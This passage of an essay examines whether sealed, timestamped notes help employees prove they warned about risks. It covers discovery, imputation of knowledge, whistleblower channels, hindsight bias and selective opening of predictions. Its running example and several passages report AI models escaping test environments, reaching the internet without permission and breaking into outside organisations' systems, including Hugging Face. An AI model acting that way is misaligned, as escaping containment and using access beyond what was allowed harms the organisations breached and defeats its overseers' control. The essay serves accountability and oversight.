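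A commitment would have added almost nothing to Brockman's journal, because the two sides disputed its meaning, not its wording or date. A time lock set for 2019 could have let Musk read the entries in time to sue, but Brockman had no reason to set one. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman what audience he had written the journal for, he replied "Myself". That privacy also made the journal persuasive in a way that a sealed record can't easily match. The engineer wrote the note with later readers in mind from its first line, so a jury may trust it less.

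### The Sutskever memos and the Amodei notes

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, made a record for other people to read. In autumn 2023 he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He testified in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he sent it as a disappearing message because he feared a leak. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned five days later.

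Although the message disappeared, a copy of the memo survived, and Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever about it. If anyone had claimed that the copy differed from what the directors read, a hash in an ordinary email to them would have settled the question without raising the risk of a leak. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever said at the trial he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal. If a lawyer had blamed a later quarrel, the hash of a note, timestamped in late 2022, would have supported his account.

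Neither hash would have made the memo's contents more reliable. Much of it rested on screenshots and accounts from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, so Sutskever was often repeating what others had told him. In court, each layer of such a document needs its own exception to, or exclusion from, the hearsay rule. A time lock would not have helped directors who had to decide within weeks, and a public copy that opened later would have caused the leak Sutskever wanted to avoid.

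An early date would have helped most in Dario Amodei's case. Amodei was a research leader at OpenAI before he left and co-founded Anthropic, now one of its main rivals. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported on private notes he had made about his time at OpenAI. A sceptic could easily suspect that he made the notes harsher after becoming a competitor. If he had published a hash of them before he left, the sceptic could have checked that the text hadn't changed since then, although Amodei's relations with Altman may have soured long before that. The date could also matter in court, since notes he wrote as an OpenAI executive about his own work might count as OpenAI's statements, while notes he wrote at Anthropic could not.

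With a time lock, Amodei could not have chosen when to publish. The public might have learned of his concerns earlier, but few people would agree to publish their frankest notes about colleagues on a date they can't change.

### When the other side demands the record

Keeping a note private doesn't exempt it from discovery, though federal courts don't allow demands that are out of proportion to the case. Cohen recounts that in the fraud case against Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, prosecutors obtained a list he had written to himself and marked confidential, as well as his top lieutenant's journal.

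Encryption doesn't exempt a note from disclosure either. A party generally has to produce electronic documents in a usable form, so the engineer can't hand over the encrypted file and keep the key. If the engineer time-locked the note in March until December and kept no readable copy, nobody could produce one before then. A judge might accept that, but would be far more suspicious if the engineer had locked the only copy after the dispute began.

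The duty to preserve evidence starts when a person reasonably expects a lawsuit. Sealing a note as future proof may suggest that the engineer expected one on 2 March. The company could then ask for the earlier drafts, the nonce and any messages to colleagues about the note. If electronic evidence is lost because someone failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and it can't be replaced, a judge can order measures to repair the harm. If that person meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to that person, or decide the case against them. In Epic Games' lawsuit against Google, the judge told jurors in 2023 that they could infer that internal chats Google had allowed to be deleted automatically were unfavourable to Google.

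A published hash makes a deletion easier to notice because it shows that a text existed. Deleting a failed forecast when a lawsuit is likely would be a serious mistake. Destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

The engineer could try to withhold the note as work product, which is material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation. But the engineer would then have to say they wrote it with a lawsuit in mind, which would give the company its argument about motive under *Tome*. The engineer also couldn't withhold the note from the company and then show it to the jury.

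Once the company has the note, it will look for statements that help its own case. A lawyer could cite an estimated 30% chance of a breach to tell the jury that even the engineer thought one was unlikely. If the engineer is the one suing, the company can quote any sentence of the note as an opposing party's statement. It can also ask for every other note the engineer sealed, including those whose predictions failed. If the note describes a dangerous weakness, the company's lawyer will ask why the engineer kept running tests in that environment.

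The contents of a sealed note can also reduce what the engineer wins. Christine McKennon sued the Nashville Banner, a newspaper, for dismissing her because of her age. She admitted in her deposition that she had copied confidential financial documents to protect herself. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the Supreme Court held that she could still sue. But if the newspaper proved that it would have dismissed her for the copying alone, she generally couldn't get her job back, and she would normally be compensated for lost pay only up to the day the newspaper found out. A company that first learns from a sealed note that an engineer recorded its confidential information could make the same argument.

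## Whether a sealed warning shows that the company knew

If the judge lets the jury see the engineer's March note, the victim (the company whose systems the model reached) still has to connect the note to the AI company's legal responsibility. The victim's lawyers could use it to argue that the risk was foreseeable, that this engineer foresaw it, or that the AI company had notice of it. A sealed note is strong evidence only that the engineer foresaw the risk, and few legal claims depend on that alone.

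### What each claim requires

In a negligence case, the jury asks whether the AI company took as much care as a reasonable company would have. The company can lose even if nobody there thought about the risk, as long as a reasonable company would have thought about it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that loss. In the safer draft of the note, the engineer estimates a 30% chance of a breach, or 5% if the company fixes the weaknesses. If a breach would cost others $40 million and the repair costs $2 million, the repair prevents an expected loss of $10 million, and skipping it looks negligent. But the AI company could call three colleagues to testify that they thought the chance was 2%. In that case the repair would prevent an expected loss of at most $800,000, which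 is less than it costs, so the decision to skip it looks sensible.

The victim may not need the note to prove that the risk was foreseeable. After OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, any AI company would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a similar breach. The note would be more useful for showing that a breach through one particular weakness was foreseeable, but the safer draft leaves that weakness out.

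Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, depend much more on what people actually knew. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, the victim needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can mean despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or "managing agent" must have been personally at fault or have approved the conduct. The state's Supreme Court held in *White v. Ultramar* (1999) that managing agents are employees with substantial discretion over decisions that set corporate policy. A safety engineer is very unlikely to be a managing agent, so the victim has to show that someone more senior knew.

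Directors have a separate duty to oversee the company, which Delaware's Court of Chancery described in *Caremark* (1996). Both OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. Only shareholders can sue over a breach of this duty, on the company's behalf, so the victim couldn't. The shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them or by consciously ignoring problems reported through it. The judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on.

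Shareholder claims that directors failed to monitor safety risks became somewhat easier to pursue after *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received worrying test results in the preceding years, but the board's minutes didn't show that anyone had told the directors. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim proceed because, if the allegations were true, the directors had made no good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risk. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX, partly because employees had no way to bring safety complaints to the board.

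So directors can't always protect themselves by saying that nobody told them. But a note the engineer showed to nobody reveals little about the board's system, because the engineer never tried to use that system. A report that reached a manager and went no further would be far better evidence. Shareholders would also need to overcome the courts' reluctance to apply *Caremark* to ordinary business risks rather than lawbreaking. SB 53 helps them here because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework can now be fined up to $1 million per violation.

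### When an employee's knowledge counts as the company's

The victim's best argument about notice is that the AI company knew what its engineer knew. Lawyers call this imputation. Section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, states the usual American rule. When an outsider has a claim against a company, the law treats the company as having notice of any fact that its agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is "material to the agent's duties to the principal". The principal is whoever the agent acts for, here the AI company. The American Law Institute notes that a federal appeals court quoted the rule in a case about homeowners whose roofers had opened packs of shingles with purchase terms printed on them. The court held the homeowners to those terms, although they had never read them.

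The rule applies even if the agent told the principal nothing. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of an art collector whose agent sells a painting as a Vermeer, knowing it is a forgery. The collector believes it is genuine but is still liable for fraud. DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement*, argues that agents often keep quiet because they sense that the principal would rather not know. If silence protected the principal, companies would have a reason to encourage it. This reasoning fits an AI company rushing to release a model, where staff have learned not to raise problems.

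Several conditions limit how much the rule can do with the engineer's note:

- **The engineer's job.** A safety engineer who examines test environments clearly needs to know about their weaknesses. A product engineer who happens to notice the same log entry may not, so the law might not impute that knowledge to the company.
- **Facts and forecasts.** The rule covers facts, such as nobody reading the alerts at night. A 30% estimate is an opinion. The safer draft contains little that a court could impute, so the victim would need the engineer's testimony or the first draft.
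- **Secrets owed to someone else.** If the engineer learned of the weakness from a friend at another company and had a legal duty to keep it confidential, the AI company isn't treated as knowing it. DeMott cites a case in which an employer was not charged with what its company doctor had learned from patients.
- **Forgetting.** A company isn't charged with a fact its agent has forgotten by the time it matters. Some courts presume that an agent still remembers something learned recently, and a timestamp helps show how recent it was.
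- **Outsiders only.** The rule concerns claims by third parties. An engineer who sues over a dismissal can't argue that the company knew about the note because the engineer did.

The last major exception is for an agent who acts against the principal. Loewenstein (2013) writes in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* that it applies when the agent's conduct is entirely adverse to the principal, and DeMott explains that mixed motives aren't enough. If an agent hides a problem with a property to protect his commission, the buyer who hired him is still treated as knowing about it, but not if the agent hides it because the seller bribed him. An engineer who keeps quiet for fear of an angry manager is like the agent protecting his commission, while one paid by a competitor to keep quiet is like the bribed agent. The AI company might say that an engineer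 who sealed a warning in order to be proved right later was working against it, but that seems closer to a mixed motive.

English courts have paid more attention to how an agent learned something. In 1884 they refused to treat a company as knowing what its secretary had heard at a relative's funeral. That objection would not apply to a weakness that a Google DeepMind engineer in London found during a test, though DeMott describes the English exception for adverse agents as wider.

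Imputation also raises a problem for the engineer. DeMott notes that agents ordinarily have a duty to tell their principals material facts, and are liable for losses caused by failing to do so. An engineer who seals a record of a serious weakness and tells nobody may have broken that duty. Companies rarely sue their employees over this, but the AI company's lawyer would raise it in cross-examination.

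The victim could even use the note to argue that the engineer who wrote it was negligent in staying silent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. The AI company might then have to pay even if no one proved that management knew anything.

### The note sealed and the note sent

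The evidence differs greatly depending on whether the engineer sealed the note on 2 March and told nobody, or emailed the warning, including the weaknesses, to a manager that day and kept a sealed copy.

| What the other side wants to prove | Sealed and told to nobody | Sent to a manager, with a sealed copy kept |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable company would have foreseen the breach | Some support | Some support, plus anything the manager replied |
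| The law should treat the company as knowing | Arguable, if the engineer knew specific facts | Strong |
| An officer or managing agent knew | No support | Only if the manager is senior enough or passed it on |
| The directors ignored a warning | No support | Only if it reached them |
| The board had no way to hear warnings | Little support | Good support, if the warning got stuck lower down |

If the engineer only sealed the note, the AI company can truthfully say that no manager received the warning. Imputation may overcome this defense when the victim seeks ordinary compensation. It doesn't when the victim seeks punitive damages, because the engineer isn't a managing agent, or when shareholders sue the directors, because imputation attributes knowledge to the company, not to each board member. Newspaper readers who have never heard of imputation will probably also find the defense persuasive.

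Two sets of lawsuits against OpenAI show how much can depend on what a company knew. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs in the other suits, over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, accuse OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to alert the authorities (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026). They say that the company's global affairs team rejected recommendations to call the police (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this.

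If somebody did make those recommendations, they matter as evidence because they reached people who could act on them. An employee who had privately sealed the sentence "we should call the police" would have proved only that one person at OpenAI thought so.

Even if the engineer emailed the warning to a manager, a timestamped copy doesn't prove that the manager opened the email. The engineer should therefore also preserve evidence of any reply, if only as a hash. A one-line answer such as "thanks, we'll look at this next quarter" proves receipt and shows what the manager decided.

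### A memo that did reach management

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster. After a flight in January 1985, Boisjoly found that hot gas had blown past the main seals in two joints. He suspected that cold weather was the cause, because the seals had been at about 53°F (12°C) at launch.

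Tests in March supported him. The engineers squeezed a ring between two plates, pulled the plates slightly apart, and measured how long the ring took to spring back and touch both again. The ring never lost contact at 100°F, but it lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. On the shuttle, the seal had to work within about 0.6 seconds of ignition. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly recalls that Thiokol's engineering managers thought the results too sensitive to release, and that NASA first saw them in July.

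On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. The *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund* (1985) begins by saying that its purpose is to make sure management is "fully aware of the seriousness" of the problem. It names the joint that worried him most, explains why the backup seal might not work, and predicts "a catastrophe of the highest order—loss of human life" if the joint failed. It also asks for a full-time team with the authority to fix the seals. Boisjoly's own manager signed the memo to show he agreed.

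Boisjoly wrote in his notebook on 15 August that the memo had "finally got some response" and that the team had held its first official meeting that day. But the team struggled to get staff and equipment. On 4 October he complained about this in an angry activity report, gave it to his boss's secretary, and never heard back. On 28 January 1986, with the air at about 36°F, a joint of the type he had named failed, and *Challenger* broke apart with seven people aboard.

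Boisjoly's boss had stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it aloud to the commission investigating the accident. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) included it in the record of its hearing on 25 February, less than a month after the disaster.

A sealed copy of Boisjoly's memo would have added almost nothing, since nobody seriously disputed when he wrote it or what was in it. The memo mattered because he had addressed it to a vice president. If he had instead sealed it in an envelope in his desk, Thiokol's management could have said it never knew how worried its engineers were, and the team might not have existed.

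A dated copy would have been more useful for the October report, because Boisjoly never learned whether anyone sent its contents further up the company. He also found it incredible that top NASA managers denied knowing about the seals, because Thiokol had given NASA headquarters a summary of the problems on 19 August. Proving that a warning reached one level of an organisation doesn't prove that it reached the next. An engineer who hears nothing back should send the warning again to someone more senior and keep a record of doing so.

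The case also shows that notice alone doesn't prevent accidents. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them.

### Channels that make someone answer

An email to a manager gives notice only as far up the company as the manager passes it. A formal channel can do better if its rules specify in advance who must read a warning and who must reply.

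The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had such a channel for its own staff. An employee who disagrees with the agency's position on a safety question, and can't settle the disagreement with a supervisor, can file a "differing professional opinion". The agency appoints a panel of three, one of them chosen from a list the employee proposes. After the panel reports, a senior official must give a written decision, which the employee can appeal to the agency's top management. The agency publishes a summary of the outcome and can release the file if the employee asks.

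Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that its equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. If an earthquake had damaged the plant the following year, the agency could not have claimed that nobody had raised the question. The agency's written answer would also have been fairer to its officials than a sealed note, because it recorded their reasons.

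The process wouldn't transfer perfectly to an AI company. The commission regulates nuclear plants and sells nothing, so a manager there can agree with a dissenter without delaying the agency's own product.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, offers less. OpenAI (2026) tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary discussions, but lets them escalate a concern to the Compliance team or use an anonymous Integrity Line, which Compliance also runs. Compliance then consults experts and may decide that the right people have already considered the issue, or send the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". The policy states that this review is not a formal investigation. The review aims to find out whether the right decision makers had enough information. That is sensible,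 but it means a concern can end with Compliance and never reach an officer or director.

OpenAI has a firmer process for reports of misconduct, which it aims to acknowledge within two business days and normally updates within 30 days. Misconduct includes intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies, so an engineer who honestly believes that someone broke one on purpose has reason to say so. The same policy counts taking documents outside OpenAI's computer systems as theft, unless the law protects it, which is another reason for an OpenAI employee to keep only a hash at home.

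AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's, but finds that it gives no right of appeal and doesn't explicitly promise quarterly reports to officers and directors. SB 53 requires those reports whether or not the policy mentions them. AIWI also notes that OpenAI hasn't ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over its discussions of an employee's report. If OpenAI claimed privilege, the victim's lawyers could learn that the engineer had sent a warning but perhaps not what managers said about it.

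Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published by December 2025, according to AIWI. Staff can report anonymously through an outside provider, NAVEX, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. An engineer reporting a weak test environment under this policy would therefore need to tie it to a commitment in the framework.

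Anthropic (2023) has logged changes to the framework since first publishing it that year. In March 2026 it posted a revised reporting policy that added channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. An engineer who is only 30% confident that a concern is right, and unsure whether anyone has broken a rule, could use this informal option. In April the company committed to regular briefings for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors. The trust could learn of a warning from a briefing, but only if whoever prepares it includes the warning.

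At other companies the recipient is harder to identify. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and no other company scored above 25%. These scores measure what companies had put in writing, so some may have had such an officer without saying so. But an employee who can't find out who is responsible for hearing warnings will have a harder time proving that the right person heard one.

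### Sealing in place of warning

The strongest moral complaint against sealed records is that people may use them to avoid warning anyone. Writing the note can feel like doing something. The engineer has taken a position, put a number on it and secured credit for being right, while the people whose systems are at risk know no more than before. If the September incident shuts down a hospital's computers, its patients could reasonably ask why the engineer prepared so carefully to be proved right but did nothing to prevent the incident.

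By the engineer's own estimate, a repair would cut the risk of a breach from 30% to 5%. Even if an internal report has only a one-in-five chance of getting the weaknesses fixed, sending it lowers the overall risk to 25%, while a sealed note that nobody knows about leaves it at 30%. Reducing the risk of a serious breach by five percentage points is worth an awkward conversation with a manager.

An engineer can send the report and seal a copy on the same afternoon, and the copy makes it harder for the company to deny or water down the warning later. But this doesn't help someone who is too frightened to report at all. AIWI cites research finding that more than nine in ten of the corporate retaliation cases brought under federal whistleblower laws involve people who had reported internally. That figure exaggerates the danger of reporting internally, because most people do so first, but the danger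 is real and legal protection is patchy. For someone who is afraid, an anonymous channel, a regulator or a lawyer is better than a sealed record, because each gets the warning to someone who can act on it.

Sealing a worry without reporting it is easier to defend when the worry is still too vague to report. An engineer who has seen one odd log entry might record a 3% chance of trouble and wait for more evidence. But the engineer might then keep adding sealed notes, and still not report anything, as the estimate rises to 30%. To help prevent this, the engineer could write in the first note what would justify a report, such as a second odd entry or an estimate above 10%, and then stick to it.

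Combining the two can also go wrong if the engineer puts more detail in the sealed version than in the report. A manager might receive a vague line about "some concerns with the test environment", while the sealed note explains how a model could get out. In October the engineer would look prescient and the manager negligent, although the manager never had the information needed to fix the problem. The sealed text should therefore contain no warning that the engineer left out of the report. The simplest way to ensure this is to send the report first and then seal an exact copy, or just its hash if the contents have to stay inside the company.

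## When a sealed prediction counts as borne out

Suppose the engineer sent the warning to a manager in March and sealed an exact copy. After the September incident, readers still have to decide whether the note predicted it, which depends mostly on the note's wording.

### What a checkable prediction contains

A colleague might have sealed this sentence on the same day: "Our testing is reckless, and sooner or later something serious will go wrong." Almost any bad news would seem to confirm this prediction, and good news couldn't refute it because the colleague can always answer that the failure is still to come.

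The safer draft of the engineer's note is much better because it gives an event (a model in internal testing reaches a computer system outside the company without permission), a deadline of 31 December and a probability of 30%. But it doesn't specify which borderline cases count or who decides.

Adding a sentence such as "Ordinary requests to public websites don't count" would settle the most likely argument about the event. The deadline needs more thought, because an incident can happen long before anyone discovers it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, Anthropic looked for similar cases after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 and found that its models had hacked into three organisations, starting as early as April. A sealed prediction about Anthropic with a deadline of 30 June would have looked wrong on 1 July and right some weeks later.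 A note therefore needs one date by which the event must happen and a later one by which evidence must appear. If there is no evidence either way by the later date, the verdict should be "unknown".

The engineer and the company both have a stake in the verdict, so neither should give it. In George's app, three AI models check each opened prediction and choose from five verdicts: supported, contradicted, partially supported, insufficient evidence, or not yet verifiable. This scale is worth copying because it separates false predictions from those nobody can check. The models are less suitable as judges because they currently come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so an OpenAI model would help decide whether a warning about OpenAI came true. An outside security researcher who agreed to the job before the engineer sealed the note would be a better judge, though even that person couldn't confirm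 an incident the company had kept secret.

The engineer also wrote in the note that the estimate falls to 5% if the company fixes the weaknesses. If the company fixes them in May and no breach occurs during the year, the warning may have been correct and may have prevented one. A reader who saw only the 30% estimate would call it a false alarm. Giving both estimates in advance avoids this, as long as the judge can find out whether the company fixed the weaknesses.

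### What hindsight does to authors and readers

Without the note, the engineer would have to rely on memory, and knowing the outcome can distort memory. The classic evidence is three experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

In the first, students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group didn't learn how it ended. Fischhoff gave each of four other groups a different ending and said it was the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the facts in the passage. Among English-speaking students, those who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those told that the British won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, which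 covered four events, learning of an ending raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and roughly doubled its odds.

Beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage was about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, Hebrew-speaking students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. An odd log entry could likewise seem more important after a breach.

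Fischhoff then told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't been told. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known the ending. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't.

In a related study that tested memory directly, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people just before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. A sealed note corrects this error.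 If hindsight doubled the odds in the engineer's memory, a 30% estimate from March would become about 46% by October.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists one success and two failures. The success, a 2021 study with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons. So the size of the bias is uncertain, at least for short passages about events the reader doesn't care about. The engineer cares a lot about having been right, which is another reason not to rely on memory.

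Sealing a note prevents the employee from changing it later, but people who open it after an incident already know what happened. They may read a vague sentence as an accurate prediction and judge the manager who ignored the concern too harshly. One way to test for this would be to show the note to people who haven't heard about the incident, along with short descriptions of four possible incidents, including the real one, and ask which one it predicts. If they can't identify the real one, the note was too vague to deserve much credit.

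### Opening only the winners

A dishonest author can guarantee a correct prediction by sealing every possible one. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a laptop can write a note for each, add a nonce, and hash them all in well under a second. The author timestamps every hash, waits for the year to end, and opens only the note with all ten answers correct. Its hash matches and its date is genuine, but it is no evidence of skill, because someone with no knowledge could have done the same.

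The same thing can happen without dishonesty. Suppose 20 employees each seal five warnings, and each warning has a 5% chance of coming true. If the 100 warnings are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and on average five will. The employees who wrote those five may sincerely believe they saw something their colleagues missed. Journalists will hear from them, but not from employees whose warnings didn't come true.

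Real warnings would overlap. If all 20 employees wrote about the same five dangers, the chance that at least one came true would fall to 22.6%. But a single incident would then produce a correct prediction from each of the 20 employees, and these would look like 20 separate pieces of evidence.

Four remedies could make selective opening harder:

- **One registered identity per author.** A custodian checks who each author is and gives each person one account. This stops one person from posing as many, but it does nothing about the 20 honest colleagues. Frightened employees may also refuse to give their names, even if the custodian publishes only an account number.
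- **A public count.** Readers learn whether the opened note was one of four or one of 400. This costs little and reveals nothing about the contents. It counts hashes, though, and one hash can cover many predictions.
- **No deletion.** George's app has this rule. George also considered allowing deletions but publicly listing the date and teaser of each deleted prediction. Neither rule helps if the custodian holds only a hash, because the author can simply never reveal the text.
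- **Forced opening of every record.** A time lock can do this. It defeats the 1,024-note trick, because the 1,023 failures open along with the success. It is also the remedy that would put off the most people, since it exposes every bad forecast and anything confidential in the notes.

An author could get around the public count by using the Merkle tree described earlier. They could put all 1,024 predictions under one published root and later open only one. Opening an entry takes more extra values when the tree is larger, so a reader who sees a long list of them has reason to ask what else is in the tree.

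None of the remedies covers notes that an author timestamps outside the registry. Readers can give such a note little credit unless its author can explain why it was the only one.

The best compromise is probably to unseal a short forecast (the event, deadline and probability) whether or not the author agrees, and let the author keep the reasons sealed. If even that is impossible, readers could count every unopened note as a failed prediction once its deadline has passed. This is harsh on someone whose settlement forbids opening a note, but it removes most of the benefit of hiding bad predictions.

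### Judging the whole set

A single incident can't show whether the engineer's 30% forecast was a good estimate. Fischhoff points out that nobody can refute a claim that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, or 98.6%. Since no such war happened, the only estimate we can rule out is 100%. A full set of forecasts, however, can give some idea of the engineer's judgement.

One common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the breach happens, the engineer's 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, while someone who knew nothing and wrote 50% would score 0.25. So if readers scored only the note that seemed to come true, the engineer would look worse than someone who knew nothing.

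A likelihood ratio compares two forecasters by dividing the probability one gave to what happened by the probability the other gave. The safer draft's three-to-one advantage over an outsider's guess is one such ratio. If the events are independent, multiplying the ratios for several forecasts gives a combined ratio.

Suppose the engineer sealed ten notes about ten separate dangers, each with a 30% estimate, and an outsider would have given each 10%.

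| Notes that come true | Engineer's Brier score | Outsider's Brier score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 4.6 to 1 for the engineer |
| 1 of 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 3.2 to 1 for the outsider |

If only one of the ten notes comes true and the engineer opens only that one, readers see evidence of three to one in the engineer's favour, when all ten notes together would give evidence of about three to one against. This happens even if the date on the opened note is honest.

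Ten forecasts are still too few to support a firm conclusion. If the outsider's 10% estimate were correct for every danger, three or more of the ten would still come true about 7% of the time. Most employees will seal fewer than ten notes in a career, so a registry would get better evidence by pooling notes from many employees. If it opened every note that gave an estimate near 30% and found that about three in ten of the predictions had come true, a company would have good reason to take the next such note seriously. That might be more useful than identifying a few gifted forecasters.

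### The evidence from preregistered research

Scientists have tried several of these remedies on their own predictions. In preregistration, researchers post a dated plan with their hypotheses before they collect data, so that they can't later pretend to have predicted whatever they found. In a Registered Report, a journal also reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. Over 300 journals now offer this format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. The promise works much like forced opening, because the journal publishes disappointing results too.

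*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose the stricter Registered Report format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but 96% is hard to believe unless many failures went unpublished.

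A dated plan without that promise seems to do much less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding Registered Reports, with 193 similar studies that had no posted plan. The preregistered studies didn't have a lower share of positive results.

The closest test of a strict registry comes from parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities. Since 2012 the Koestler Parapsychology Unit in Edinburgh has run a registry whose administrators review the plan for each hypothesis-testing study and request changes to almost every one. They then post the plan publicly, and the researchers can't withdraw it once testing has begun. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found that results supported 16% of the hypotheses in this registry, compared with 46.6% in unregistered studies from the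 same journals. They suggest that registries work only when they scrutinize plans carefully and have rules against hiding studies. This evidence is only suggestive, because Watt helped found the registry and studies were not randomly assigned to it, but it fits the weak result for ordinary preregistration. Even in this registry, eight of the 53 studies had not yet returned results and researchers had abandoned five.

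It is hard to have someone check whether a sealed forecast is specific enough, because the reviewer would have to read it and the employee may have no right to show it to anyone except perhaps a lawyer. A form with separate boxes for the event, the deadline, the probability and who will judge the outcome would prevent some vagueness without anyone else reading the forecast.

Publishing a plan also doesn't stop authors from misdescribing it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every clinical trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. Of 67 trials, 58 departed from their registered plans without properly disclosing it, and the articles added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. Goldacre's team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58, and the journals published 23. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study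 registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 audits and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had changed a main outcome, though many audits hadn't recorded whether the researchers disclosed the change. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) found that 93 of 134 preregistered papers gave a hypothesis that was missing from the original plan or different from the one in it.

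Anyone could have compared those articles with the plans, but checking each trial took Goldacre's team one to seven hours, and few people do such work unpaid. An engineer who tells a reporter in October "I predicted this" may be describing the March note as loosely as the articles described the plans. A registry should therefore assign someone to compare the opened text with the claim.

### What an earlier note about Hugging Face would have needed

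The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face's systems is a good case for applying these criteria because OpenAI has published a dated timeline in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). An employee could have predicted only the events that happened after they sealed their note.

| Note sealed on | What had already happened | What would still have been a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | None of the events in OpenAI's timeline | That agents would get out of a test at all |
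| 1 June | Agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had noticed some unauthorised access | That they would break into another organisation's systems |
| 28 June | A monitoring alert had gone off, and staff had let the evaluation continue | The same, with stronger warning signs |
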